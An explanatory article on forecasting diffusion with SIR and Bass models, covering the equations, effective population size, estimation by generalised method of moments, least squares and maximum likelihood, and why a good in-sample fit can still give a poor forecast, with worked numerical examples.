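# Forecasting diffusion with SIR models: why a good fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast

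## The SIR model and what it is asked to forecast

An SIR model is a set of equations for how something spreads from person to person. It divides a population into people who don't have it but could get it (the susceptible, S), people who have it and are passing it on (the infected or active, I), and people who no longer pass it on (the recovered or removed, R). Epidemiologists developed the model for infectious disease. Researchers in marketing, sociology and the history of science now use the same equations, or similar ones, to model the spread of products, technologies, websites and ideas.

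An SIR model fitted to the first part of a series often follows that data very closely but then fails to match the later data. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) call this "somewhat paradoxical" because such models have lasted by fitting data well in many studies, yet it is hard to get reliable forecasts from them.

In a well-known case, *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014) fitted a variant of the SIR model to ten years of weekly Google searches for "Facebook" and reported a high-quality fit. Extended forward, the best curve fell to 20% of its maximum by December 2014, but Facebook's monthly user count kept rising for years after that date. Searches are only a proxy for users, which is a separate weakness. The model's structure explains at least part of the error. In this variant, people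 quit a network through contact with others who have already quit, and *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) showed that the model always ends in the network's extinction. The model would therefore have predicted an eventual decline whatever the data, and the fit determined only its timing.

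Most failures are harder to trace. Forecasters usually suspect a biased estimator, early data that hold too little information, a wrong assumption about who meets whom, or a process that changed after they fitted the model. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what a forecaster assumes by using the SIR equations.

### The equations

In the standard form, with N for the total population,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I .$$

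The term βSI/N is the number of people newly reached per unit of time. If everyone else were still susceptible, one active person would pass on whatever is spreading at rate β, the transmission rate. Only a share S/N of the people they meet are susceptible, so the rate per active person is βS/N, and I active people together produce βSI/N. Using S/N for this share assumes homogeneous mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

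The term γI is the rate at which people stop being active, or recover. In each unit of time a fixed fraction γ of the active people recover, however long they have been active, so the average active spell is 1/γ. With γ = 0.2 per day, people stay active for five days on average. People who leave one group enter the next, so S + I + R always equals N. Nobody joins the population, and recovered people never become susceptible again.

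In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) presented these equations as a special case of a broader theory in which infectiousness and recovery vary with the time since infection. Most later users adopted the special case.

### Growth rate, peak and final reach

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to

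$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma) I .$$

The number of active people then grows exponentially at rate β − γ and doubles every ln 2/(β − γ) units of time. This rate does not depend on N, so an outbreak in a village and one in a country look the same at this stage if β and γ are the same.

Growth slows as susceptible people become scarcer. Written as (βS/N − γ)I, the second equation is zero when

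$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{1}{R_0} .$$

Here R0 = β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one active person reaches in a fully susceptible population. I grows above this threshold, because each active person more than replaces themselves, and declines below it. People still become active after the peak, but too few to replace those who stop.

To find where the spread ends, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

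$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{N}{R_0 S} .$$

Integrating from the start, when S ≈ N and I ≈ 0, gives

$$I = N - S + \frac{N}{R_0} \ln\frac{S}{N} .$$

At the end I is zero again. Let z be the share of the population reached by then, so that S = (1 − z)N. Substituting and rearranging gives the final-reach equation,

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z} .$$

The unknown appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it numerically. Zero is always a solution, and a positive one exists only when R0 is above 1. The table shows three pairs of rates, chosen to give the same early growth.

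| β (per day) | γ (per day) | Early growth rate (per day) | R0 | Still susceptible at the peak | Active at the peak | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 67% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 33% | 30% | 94% |

All three epidemics double about every three and a half days at first. A forecaster who saw only that growth, and did not know how long people stay active, could not tell whether an epidemic would reach 58% of the population or 94%.

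The final reach is also very sensitive to R0 when R0 is near 1. Raising R0 from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the final reach from about 18% to about 31%, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only four percentage points. Kermack and McKendrick noticed this and thought it might explain why large epidemics sometimes break out with very little apparent cause.

The equation needs a small change if some people are immune from the start, because only the susceptible share can catch anything. The Institute for Disease Modeling's *Outbreak size in the SIR model (Kermack-McKendrick relation)*, a notebook for testing simulation software, uses that more general version as its benchmark for simulated outbreaks among 100,000 people. (A comment in its code puts the expected reach for R0 = 3 at just under 80%. That is the figure for R0 = 2.)

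### The effective population

So far N has been the population, a number one could look up. In forecasting it rarely is, because the data rarely count everyone.

Suppose a disease spreads through a city of a million people and the health authority records one infection in ten. If we multiply S, I and R by 0.1 and replace N with 100,000, all three equations still hold with the same β and γ. Baek and colleagues prove this for any constant fraction. The recorded epidemic therefore also follows the SIR model, with an effective population equal to the real population times the share of infections recorded. That share is usually unknown, because some infections cause no symptoms and testing is limited, so N has to be estimated too.

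The forecast total is z times N, so if the estimate of N is wrong by half, the total is too. With R0 = 2, the city would eventually record about 80,000 cases. If the authority detected one infection in five, the city would record about 160,000, although the growth rate and R0 would be the same. One of the main disputes about these models is whether early data can determine N at all.

The same scaling lets a forecaster use a proxy for infections. Absil, Diao and Diallo (2020), in *Assessment of COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts from a simplified SIR model*, treat the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital as a constant but unknown fraction of the infected. Their S is in effect the number of people who could still end up in hospital. The scaling works only while the fraction stays constant, and they preferred hospital counts to case counts because they thought decisions about whom to admit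 were steadier over time than decisions about whom to test.

For a product, N is the number of people who would ever buy it. No census records this number, and it is often what the company wants to know.

### Models in which nobody stops

Setting γ = 0 removes recovery. Everyone is then either susceptible or active, and S = N − I, which leaves one equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I \left(1 - \frac{I}{N}\right) .$$

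This is the SI model. Its solution is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape that is steepest when I reaches N/2 and levels off at N.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, adds people who adopt without any prompting from others:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(p + \beta \frac{I}{N}\right)(N - I) .$$

Marketing researchers call p the coefficient of innovation and β (usually written q) the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic equation. If p is small compared with β, as it tends to be for things that spread by word of mouth, adoption is fastest a little before half of the eventual adopters have joined. Baek and colleagues combined the Bass and SIR models into a single system with both p and γ. The Bass model is the case γ = 0 and the SIR model is the case p = 0, which is why results about one often carry over to the other.

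The models differ in what determines the final total. In an SIR model it depends on N and R0, since the spread can die out with many people still susceptible. In the logistic and Bass models everyone in N eventually adopts, so the final total is N itself, which the forecaster has to estimate directly as a parameter.

### From plague to physics

Kermack and McKendrick were trying to explain why epidemics end. The two common answers were that the disease runs out of susceptible people and that the germ loses its virulence. They showed that an epidemic with constant rates can end without either, because it starts to decline once the susceptible population falls to a threshold.

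They illustrated this with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, which their curve follows well. They treated human plague as a reflection of plague in rats, and assumed that all rats were equally susceptible and equally exposed. They wrote that none of this was strictly true, and that readers should not draw conclusions about the actual values of the constants.

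The caution was justified. In *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, Bacaër (2012) calls the chart the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology and finds that a model with constant rates can match the deaths only if those rates take quite unrealistic values. Reports from the time also show that plague returned to Bombay seasonally every year from 1897 until at least 1911. The 1906 epidemic therefore waned with the season, not because the number of susceptible people had fallen below a threshold. A constant-rate SIR curve has a single peak, so anyone who had used it in the summer of 1906 to forecast the next year would have missed the next epidemic.

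Researchers began to model social contagion with epidemic equations in the 1950s, and within about a decade they had applied them to rumours and scientific ideas. Few of these models were tested against real data. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) tested such models on the spread of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to organise long calculations about interacting particles. They went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan for the first six years, and of the Soviet Union for the first eight, and counted the authors who used the diagrams. They then fitted several epidemic models to the cumulative counts. Their SIR model had two extra terms, for physicists entering and leaving the field.

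*Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) defines infection as first using or publishing a Feynman diagram, and recovery as moving on to other methods or retiring. The analogy works fairly well for infection but less well for recovery. No immune system clears an idea from a person's mind, and a physicist who drops the diagrams for one project can use them again in the next, which an SIR model does not allow. By 1953, Feynman himself was working almost entirely on superfluidity, but he was still supervising some students who used the diagrams.

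The fitted rates imply that adopters in all three countries kept the idea for years, closer to the length of a career than of an illness, which produced very high reproduction numbers (R0). The best-fitting SIR curves had an R0 of about 12 for the United States, 50 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. The American and Japanese figures are uncertain, since R0 averaged about 7 and 17, respectively, across all the parameter combinations that the researchers kept.

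The SIR curves missed the data by fewer than three authors per data point on average, though versions with an incubation stage for apprentices fit better in every country. The study is weak evidence about forecasting because none of the three series had begun to level off when the counts stopped, and the researchers used the counts to estimate rates and compare models without holding any back as a test. They also acknowledged that N is hard to estimate, since counting every physicist who had not yet adopted could grossly overstate the susceptible group, and counting only those who eventually adopted could understate it.

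### Good fits and bad forecasts

To test a forecast, the forecaster splits the series and uses the first part, called the fitting window, to estimate the parameters with a method such as least squares or the generalised method of moments. In-sample fit is how closely the model follows the data in that window. An out-of-sample forecast is the model's prediction for data not used in the estimation.

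Absil and colleagues warn that a close fit to past data does not imply accurate forecasts. Their model, with only four estimated numbers, tracked about 120 days of hospital counts in the first COVID-19 wave, with errors only 9% as large as the data's own variation around their mean in Belgium and 6% in France. They point out that a polynomial of degree eight fits the Belgian data even better but forecasts abysmally. When they fitted their own model only to data from before the peak, it poorly predicted the peak's timing and height and the decline that followed.

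A good fit is even weaker evidence of an accurate forecast when the model is more flexible. If β and γ can change from day to day, one can calculate values that reproduce the recorded S, I and R. *Epidemiological Forecasting with Model Reduction of Compartmental Models*, a 2020 paper on COVID-19 forecasting, notes that such a model can match essentially any epidemic series perfectly once the noise is smoothed out. But a forecast requires future values of β and γ, which a perfect fit to past data does not provide.

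When the forecasts do fail, they tend to fail in one of three ways:

- **Overshoot:** the forecast runs above the later data.
- **Early saturation:** the forecast levels off while the real spread continues. If the series counts currently active people instead of a running total, this shows up as a peak that comes too soon.
- **Final reach too low:** the forecast total is smaller than the number of people the thing eventually reaches.

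Absil and colleagues explain how misjudging one parameter can make a forecast too high or too low. Any reasonable fit has to reproduce the growth in the fitting window, and that growth depends on the transmission parameter multiplied by the number of susceptible people. If the fit overestimates the transmission parameter, it therefore underestimates the number of susceptible people. The number of susceptible people in the model then falls too quickly, and the forecast peak is too early and too low. If the errors are reversed, the peak is too late and too high.

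A single forecast can also fail in one way and then another. Suppose a hypothetical product spreads along a logistic curve from 100 users to 10,000, with a growth rate of 0.2 per week. A forecaster with six weeks of data estimates a slightly higher rate, 0.235, and an N of 5,000, half the true value.

| Week | Actual users | Fitted curve and forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 181 | 179 |
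| 6 (end of fitting window) | 324 | 349 |
| 12 | 1,002 | 1,176 |
| 19 | 3,111 | 3,072 |
| 30 | 8,030 | 4,774 |
| Eventually | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Within the window, the curve is never off by more than 10%, an error that noisy data could easily hide. By week 12 the forecast is 17% too high. It falls below the actual series around week 19, flattens while the product is still gaining users, and finishes at half the true total. A forecaster who saw in week 12 that the forecast was too high might well reduce N, even though it is already too small.

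## Fitting an SIR model by the generalised method of moments

To forecast with an SIR model, the forecaster must first estimate β, γ and usually N from a few weeks of counts. One way to do this is the generalised method of moments (GMM), which chooses the values that bring certain averages of the model's errors as close to zero as possible. Hansen (1982) set out the general theory in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, and economists have relied on it ever since. GMM's main attraction is that the forecaster has to specify only a few averages, not the full probability distribution of the data.

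### From the SIR equations to moment conditions

The SIR equations run in continuous time, but counts arrive by the day or week, so the first step is to rewrite the model in periods. Let S_t and I_t be the numbers of susceptible and active people at the start of period t, C_t the new cases during it and D_t the recoveries. The model predicts βI_tS_t/N new cases and γI_t recoveries. Its errors are therefore

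$$u_t = C_t - \beta \frac{I_t S_t}{N}, \qquad v_t = D_t - \gamma I_t .$$

Real counts scatter around these predictions, because chance partly decides who meets whom. If the model and its parameters are right, though, the scatter has no lean in either direction:

$$E[u_t] = 0, \qquad E[v_t] = 0 .$$

These are moment conditions, "moment" being the statistician's word for an average of this kind. Nobody can observe the true expectation, so the forecaster replaces it with the average over the fitting window and solves for the parameters:

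$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum C_t}{\sum I_t S_t / N}, \qquad \hat\gamma = \frac{\sum D_t}{\sum I_t} .$$

The estimate of γ is total recoveries divided by the total time people spent active. The estimate of β is total new cases divided by that same total time, reduced to account for contacts who were no longer susceptible.

Suppose the data cover three days:

| Day | Active at start | New cases | Recoveries | Fitted new cases, N = 1,000 | Fitted new cases, N = 10,000 |
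|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 4 | 14.9 | 15.0 |

There were 9 recoveries over 47 person-days, so γ is 9/47, or about 0.19. Estimating β requires S, which depends on N. If N = 1,000, with ten people active on the first morning and nobody yet recovered, S is 990, 983 and 973 on the three days. The denominator is then 46.05, and β is 32/46.05, or about 0.69. With N = 10,000, the denominator is 46.91 and β is about 0.68.

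Both versions match each day's new cases to within a quarter of a case. Both have an R0 of about 3.6, so by the final-reach equation about 97% of N is eventually reached. But one forecasts a total of about 970 people and the other about 9,700, entirely because the forecaster entered a different value of N in each.

### Instruments

The conditions so far give every period's error the same weight. Multiplying the errors by some other variable before averaging produces further conditions from the same data. Econometricians call that variable an instrument. Anything known at the start of the period can serve, as long as it does not help to predict the error. Using the number of active people gives

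$$E[I_t u_t] = 0 ,$$

which rules out a model that predicts too few new cases when many people are active and too many when few are. The plain average is the special case in which the instrument is the constant 1.

Instruments matter most when one of the model's explanatory variables is correlated with the error. The textbook chapter *Generalized Method of Moments* explains that least squares is then biased and that more data do not remove the bias. This can easily happen with epidemic counts. If a health authority miscounts the active people, the mistake enters both I_t and u_t, and I_t is no longer a valid instrument. An earlier count might still be valid, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to today's.

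With fewer conditions than parameters, there is no unique solution. With as many conditions as parameters, the model is "just identified" and the conditions can normally be solved exactly. With more conditions than parameters, it is "overidentified", and in general no choice of parameters sets every average to zero.

Estimation requires enough conditions, and they must also depend on the parameters in different ways. To estimate N along with β from the three-day data, the forecaster needs two conditions on new cases, which the constant and I_t supply. Solving them gives β ≈ 0.69 and N ≈ 1,332, which looks plausible. But if day 3 had brought 14 new cases instead of 15, the estimate of N would have been about 204, and with 16 it would have been about −255, which is impossible. The estimate is this sensitive because S/N is so close to 1 in all three periods that the conditions barely depend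 on N.

### Weights and standard errors

An overidentified model needs a compromise between conditions that cannot all hold exactly in the sample. Write θ for the parameters, g(θ) for the list of sample averages and T for the number of periods. GMM minimises

$$Q(\theta) = T \, g(\theta)' \, W \, g(\theta) .$$

The weighting matrix W determines how much each moment condition's deviation from zero counts in the GMM objective. With two conditions and no cross-terms, the objective is T(w₁g₁² + w₂g₂²), a weighted sum of the squared deviations.

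If the moment conditions hold, any sensible W leads to the right parameters given enough data, but some choices give much less noisy estimates. Hansen showed that setting W to the inverse of Ω, the covariance matrix of the conditions, gives the most precise estimates. This choice gives noisy averages less weight and avoids double-counting conditions that largely overlap. The weighting matters for epidemics because the average of I_t u_t depends mostly on the days when the most people are infected, which also have the largest random errors.

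There is a circularity here, since Ω depends on the errors and the errors depend on the parameters. Two-step estimation gets around it:

1. Minimise Q with a simple W, such as one that weights all conditions equally, to get preliminary estimates.
2. Compute the errors at those estimates, use them to estimate Ω, and minimise Q again with the inverse of that estimate as W.

One can also repeat the second step until the estimates stop changing, or let Ω vary with the parameters throughout the minimisation. All these versions agree in large samples but can differ in small ones, such as a fitting window of three or four weeks. If reporting delays move Monday's cases into Tuesday's count, the errors on the two days are correlated, and Ω must also include the covariances between days.

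Standard errors come from the same ingredients. Let G be the matrix of slopes of the averages with respect to the parameters. With the efficient weights,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(G' \, \Omega^{-1} G\right)^{-1} .$$

A parameter has a small standard error if moving it slightly would push the averages far from zero relative to their noise. In the three-day example, if the counts have Poisson noise (whose variance equals its mean), the standard error is about 0.12 for β and 0.06 for γ. The values of β for the two population sizes differ by only about a tenth of β's standard error. This calculation treats N as known, so it leaves out the uncertainty about N, which is by far the largest source of uncertainty about the final total. A forecast band simulated from these standard errors alone would therefore be too narrow.

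### The J-test

With efficient weights, the minimised value of Q is called the J-statistic. If there are K conditions and L parameters, and all the conditions are true, J approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − L degrees of freedom. A value far in the upper tail is evidence that at least one condition is false, but it does not show which one, although the sizes of the individual averages can give a hint. When K equals L, J is zero whatever the data, so the test cannot reject a just-identified model.

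For the test on the three-day data, holding N fixed and estimating β alone from both conditions on new cases leaves one degree of freedom. With Poisson noise, J is below 0.001 both for N = 1,000, which gives a forecast of 970, and for N = 10,000, which gives a forecast of 9,700. Rejection at the 5% level requires J above 3.84, so both models pass easily. The chi-square approximation is unreliable with three data points, but no reasonable correction would lead to rejecting either model.

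A small objective or a passed J-test shows that the chosen averages match inside the fitting window, up to noise. If transmission had dropped halfway through the window, for example, a model with constant β would leave mostly positive errors before the drop and mostly negative ones after it, and a test using an instrument that rises with time could detect this. But the test cannot confirm that N is right when the conditions hardly depend on N, and it cannot show that β and γ will keep their values after the window.

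Econometricians have tests for parameters that change. *Predictive Tests* extends one family of these tests, designed for models estimated by GMM, to changes at an unknown date. The tests check for instability within a sample, so a forecaster can use them only to detect changes that have already affected the data.

A model can also pass because the test is too weak to detect its faults. Bowsher (2000), in *On Testing Overidentifying Restrictions in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, simulated panels (data that follow many units over time) in which each value depends on the one before. The standard test had no power at panel sizes common in applied work. This result does not carry over directly to a single epidemic series, which is a different kind of data, but it is a good reason to check, before relying on a pass, whether the test would have rejected a model known to be wrong.

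### Moment conditions for epidemics

The simple conditions above come from the aggregate SIR equations. In *Matching Theory and Evidence on Covid-19 using a Stochastic Network SIR Model*, Pesaran and Yang (2021) instead start with a model of individuals and derive a condition for the aggregate counts from it.

In their model, people meet at random each day, k contacts each on average. Every contact with an active person adds an amount τ to a susceptible person's exposure. The person becomes infected if the total exceeds a threshold, which varies randomly between people and days and follows an exponential distribution. With m active contacts, the chance of escaping infection that day is then e^(−τm). Pesaran and Yang average this over the possible contacts, for a large population and a small τ. If i_t is the share of the population that is active and c_t the share ever infected, the result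 is

$$E\left[\frac{1 - c_{t+1}}{1 - c_t} \,\Big|\, i_t\right] \approx e^{-\beta i_t}, \qquad \beta \approx \tau k .$$

The fraction on the left is the share of susceptible people who are still susceptible a day later. When few people are active, e^(−βi) is close to 1 − βi, and the condition becomes the discretised SIR equation for new cases. τ and k appear in this equation only as the product τk, so one cannot tell from case counts whether a population has halved its contacts or halved the risk of each contact.

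Pesaran and Yang estimate β from the last two or three weeks of data by choosing the value that minimises the squared differences between the two sides. They then move the window forward a day and repeat, which gives an estimate of β for each date. Each window has one parameter and in effect one condition, so the J-test cannot be applied.

The standard theory of GMM assumes a long series with stable statistical properties, but an epidemic's properties change over time. Pesaran and Yang use short windows, and their precision comes from the number of people rather than the length of the series. They checked this on 1,000 simulated epidemics with a true R0 of 3. In weeks 7 to 9, the typical error of a two-week estimate was about 0.06 in a population of 10,000 and 0.02 in one of 100,000. The errors were nearly twice as large in weeks 4 to 6 and more than four times as large in weeks 13 to 15,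 when there were few active cases. The first three weeks were too noisy to include. These are good results, but estimation was made much easier by using the true population size, the true recovery rate and a complete count of infections.

Reported case counts from the actual pandemic miss many infections, so Pesaran and Yang added a multiplication factor m, the ratio of true to reported cases. For a census population of n, the effective population is N = n/m. The moment condition cannot determine m while reported cases are very few, so they set m to 5 until reported cases reached 1% of the population. They found that any value from 2 to 7 gave virtually the same β during that phase.

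This is reassuring for estimating how fast the disease is spreading now. But it is a problem for forecasting the final number of reported cases, because those values of m correspond to effective populations from a half to a seventh of the census figure.

Above the 1% threshold, they estimated β and m together by the simulated method of moments, which replaces an expected value with an average over many simulated epidemics when the formula is unavailable or awkward. In six European countries, they estimated that true infections were 4 to 10 times the reported number around October 2020 and 2 to 3 times in April 2021. If that is right, the effective population N grew substantially in about six months as testing improved, and a forecast with a constant N would have been too low even if everything else in it had been correct.

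Their simulated cases follow the several waves of the pandemic fairly well, but this is in-sample fit. The simulations used values of β estimated from the same waves, two weeks at a time, and the comparison used recorded cases already scaled up by the estimated m.

Chudik, Pesaran and Rebucci (2021), in *COVID-19 Time-varying Reproduction Numbers Worldwide*, applied the same condition to every country and region in Johns Hopkins University's case data. Records of recoveries did not exist for Spain and the United Kingdom and were poor for France and Italy, so they reconstructed the number of active cases from reported cases alone, by assuming that one in fourteen recovers each day. This is practical, but it makes the recovery equation hold by construction, so the data cannot be used to test the assumed γ.

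They used 14-day windows, set m to 3 and took seven-day averages of the counts to remove the weekly reporting cycle. They began estimating only once new cases averaged more than 50 a day, because an earlier estimate is in effect a ratio of two very small numbers. In China, the estimated effective reproduction number (R0 adjusted for current behaviour and for the people already infected) fell below one within 30 days of the lockdowns, but in the rest of the world taken together it never really did so before the end of 2020.

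The aim was to explain why β changed. In a later version, *Social Distancing, Vaccination and Evolution of COVID-19 Transmission Rates in Europe*, Chudik, Pesaran and Rebucci (2022) related β in nine European countries to government restrictions, voluntary caution, economic support for people who stayed at home, vaccination and the Delta variant. They estimated an R0 close to 5 and found that vaccination was the most important influence on transmission in 2021. A forecaster in the spring of 2020 could have used the same moment condition to estimate the current β reasonably well. To forecast the following year, they would also have needed to predict those five influences, including the arrival of vaccines and a variant that did not yet exist.

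### Least squares and maximum likelihood

Forecasters more often fit SIR models by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, or by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The lecture notes *Single-Equation GMM* list both as special cases of GMM. Both methods set a derivative to zero, and that derivative is itself an average over the data.

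In the discretised SIR model with N fixed, least squares amounts to using I_tS_t/N as the instrument. Maximum likelihood with Poisson counts leads to exactly the simple moment estimate, total new cases divided by the sum of I_tS_t/N. This is what the methods give for the three-day data:

| Method | β if N = 1,000 | β if N = 10,000 | N, if estimated along with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple moments | 0.695 | 0.682 | 1,332 |
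| Least squares | 0.695 | 0.681 | 4,783 |
| Maximum likelihood (Poisson) | 0.695 | 0.682 | about 1,370 |

The simple moments use only the constant as an instrument when N is fixed, and add I_t when it is not. The three methods agree on β to within about a thousandth, but the largest estimate of N is more than three times the smallest. If there had been 16 new cases on day 3, none of the methods would have given a positive estimate of N.

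Maximum likelihood is normally the most precise method in large samples if the forecaster has specified the distribution of the data correctly. If a few people cause most of the infections, counts vary far more than a Poisson model allows, and a Poisson likelihood gives standard errors that are too small. The moment conditions can still hold because they involve only averages, and GMM can estimate Ω from the errors.

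The likelihood in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) requires the time of every infection and recovery, which public surveillance almost never provides. When some infections or recoveries are unobserved, the likelihood can become impossible to compute in practice. For this reason, *Estimating diffusion and adoption parameters in networks* (Stephan, 2021) uses moment conditions for villages where researchers could see who had adopted a product but not who had heard of it.

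Albano, Giorno and Torres-Ruiz (2024), in *Inference of a Susceptible-Infectious (SI) stochastic model*, compared a GMM-based procedure with maximum likelihood on simulated epidemics without recovery. Across ten combinations of transmission rate and noise, the average errors in the transmission rate ranged from about 8% to 40%, but never differed between the methods by more than 0.3 percentage points. In one setting the true rate was 0.4, and both methods overestimated it, with estimates between 0.46 and 0.51. Maximum likelihood estimated the size of the random fluctuations far more accurately than the GMM-based procedure in some settings and clearly less accurately in others.

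Both methods were given the population size, which was 200 people in every simulation. For real epidemics that have not yet levelled off, Albano and colleagues suggest a rough first estimate of the population size based on the largest number of infected people observed so far, and leave improving it to later work. Early in an epidemic, this estimate could be a small fraction of the eventual total, and a forecaster who kept it would predict that the epidemic would level off almost immediately.

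## The view that the estimator is at fault

Albano and colleagues' rough estimate of the population size is low because it relies on the largest count so far. Marketing researchers found that much more careful methods often underestimate it too. In the Bass model, forecasters usually estimate N, the ceiling on adoption, together with the coefficients of innovation (p) and imitation (β). If the method tends to underestimate N, early forecasts will level off too soon even when the model is right, and a better method should improve them.

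### Ceilings that rise as data arrive

The main evidence for this view is in Van den Bulte and Lilien's *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), which starts from three regularities in published estimates. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. The estimate of β tended to fall as researchers added later data, and it also tended to fall as the estimated ceiling rose. These patterns are suspicious because the model treats N and β as constants, so their values shouldn't depend on when someone estimates them.

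Van den Bulte and Lilien then re-estimated the Bass model for twelve innovations, including air conditioners, colour televisions, CT scanners, corn and compulsory schooling, adding later observations step by step. Franses (2003) later reused the twelve series in *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*. On average, a 10% increase in observed cumulative penetration went with roughly a 5% increase in the estimate of N, a 10% decrease in β and a 15% increase in p.

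Real series can drift for many reasons, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model, which made the model correct by construction. The estimates drifted by about as much as in the real series. Under conditions typical of marketing data, nonlinear least squares could underestimate N and p by 20% and overestimate β by 30%. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many data points there were and how far below the ceiling the series stopped. The simulations covered only nonlinear least squares, which *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the preferred standard for many researchers. But according to *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026), Van den Bulte and Lilien thought that ordinary least squares and maximum likelihood probably have the same problem.

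Errors of this size are hard to notice before sales peak. For a hypothetical product with p = 0.02, β = 0.4 per year and N = 10,000, estimates that are off by exactly those percentages give a predicted sales peak that is almost the right height (about 1,105 a year instead of 1,102) and about eight months early. But predicted sales in year ten are 29% too low, and the predicted final number of adopters is 2,000 too low.

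The simulations show that a biased estimator is enough to produce the drift, but not that it produced all of the drift in the real series. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that ignoring population growth, prices and marketing, or differences between people would also tend to make the estimate of N rise and the estimate of β fall over time. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found opposite patterns in the estimates depending on the skew of the adoption curve, which a bias that always lowers the ceiling can't easily explain.

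Van den Bulte and Lilien tried a more flexible model on six innovations, and the extra parameters made the drift worse. They attribute the drift to ill-conditioning, which means that the data vary too little to estimate all the model's parameters precisely, and each extra parameter adds to that problem.

### Why the ceiling lands near the last observation

The mechanism is easiest to see in the regression that Bass originally used. Let X_t be the number of new adopters in period t and I_{t−1} the total number before it. Then

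$$X_t = p\,(N - I_{t-1}) + \frac{\beta}{N} I_{t-1} (N - I_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t .$$

This expands to a parabola in I_{t−1}. When β is larger than p, new adoption rises at first, peaks, and returns to zero when total adoption reaches N. Estimating the ceiling N therefore means extending the fitted parabola to where it crosses zero. Early data all lie on the rising side, where the curvature that determines this point is barely visible. If sales happen to be weak in the last year or two, the fitted parabola bends more sharply and crosses zero soon after the last observation.

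This happens with compact discs. Boswijk, Fok and Franses (2009), in *A new multivariate product growth model*, list the share of music sales that CDs made up in the United States each year from 1983 to 1996. Fitting Bass's regression to longer and longer parts of that series gives the following estimates:

| Data up to | Share reached | Estimated ceiling | Estimated β (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
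| 1988 | 22.3% | 23.2% | 1.08 |
| 1990 | 38.7% | 63.4% | 0.44 |
| 1992 | 52.5% | 61.0% | 0.48 |
| 1994 | 65.6% | 75.6% | 0.36 |

By 1996 the share was 77.3%, higher than every estimated ceiling in the table. The share had grown by 6.3 percentage points in 1987 and 5.9 in 1988. With only five annual changes to fit, this slight slowdown put the estimated ceiling less than one point above the current share. β moves in the opposite direction to the estimated ceiling each time, because a more sharply curved parabola needs faster early growth to fit the same data. A single series can't show how much of this is bias, since the true ceiling may also have risen during those years.

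Noise in the other direction doesn't necessarily cancel this out. An unusually strong final year flattens the parabola, which makes the estimated ceiling enormous or nonsensical, like the population of −255 in the three-day epidemic above. A forecaster will probably discard such an absurd estimate, but will keep a ceiling slightly above current sales because it looks plausible. So even if the noise were symmetrical, the estimates that forecasters use would tend to be too low.

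### Changing the error term

*On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model* (Boswijk and Franses, 2005) proposed a different model of the noise. Bass's regression assumes that the errors are independent from year to year and equally variable throughout. If a recession depresses sales for two years, the regression can easily treat the slump as the start of saturation.

In their version, sales fluctuate around the path that the Bass model implies and tend to return to it. For annual data, their equation is

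$$X_t - X_{t-1} = \alpha\,(X^*_{t-1} - X_{t-1}) + X_{t-1}^{\,\gamma}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad X^*_{t-1} = (N - I_{t-1})\left(p + \beta\frac{I_{t-1}}{N}\right).$$

Here X* is the level of sales that the Bass model implies for the current number of adopters, and α is the speed at which sales return to it. If α is 0.5 and sales are 200 units below X*, the model predicts that they will rise by 100 next year, apart from noise. The factor X^γ makes the noise larger when sales are larger. In an earlier version, *The Econometrics Of The Bass Diffusion Model* (2002), Boswijk and Franses argued that uncertainty about the cumulative total should shrink near the start of the process and near the ceiling.

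To estimate the model, one picks a value of γ (typically ½ or 1), divides the equation by X^γ so that the remaining noise has constant variance, and then chooses α, p, β and N to minimise the sum of squared errors. The only explanatory variable not already in Bass's regression is last year's sales.

In simulations, Boswijk and Franses found that the older methods seriously overstated the precision of their estimates and that the estimates of some parameters were substantially biased. They also showed that the usual t-statistics don't follow a t-distribution in this model, so the standard tables give misleading confidence intervals. They found the same type of bias in twelve series on compact-disc penetration, which their model forecast more accurately.

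However, as Boswijk and colleagues explain, the proof that the estimates converge on the true values holds only if observations become ever more frequent within a fixed period. A forecaster with eight annual sales totals is far from meeting that condition.

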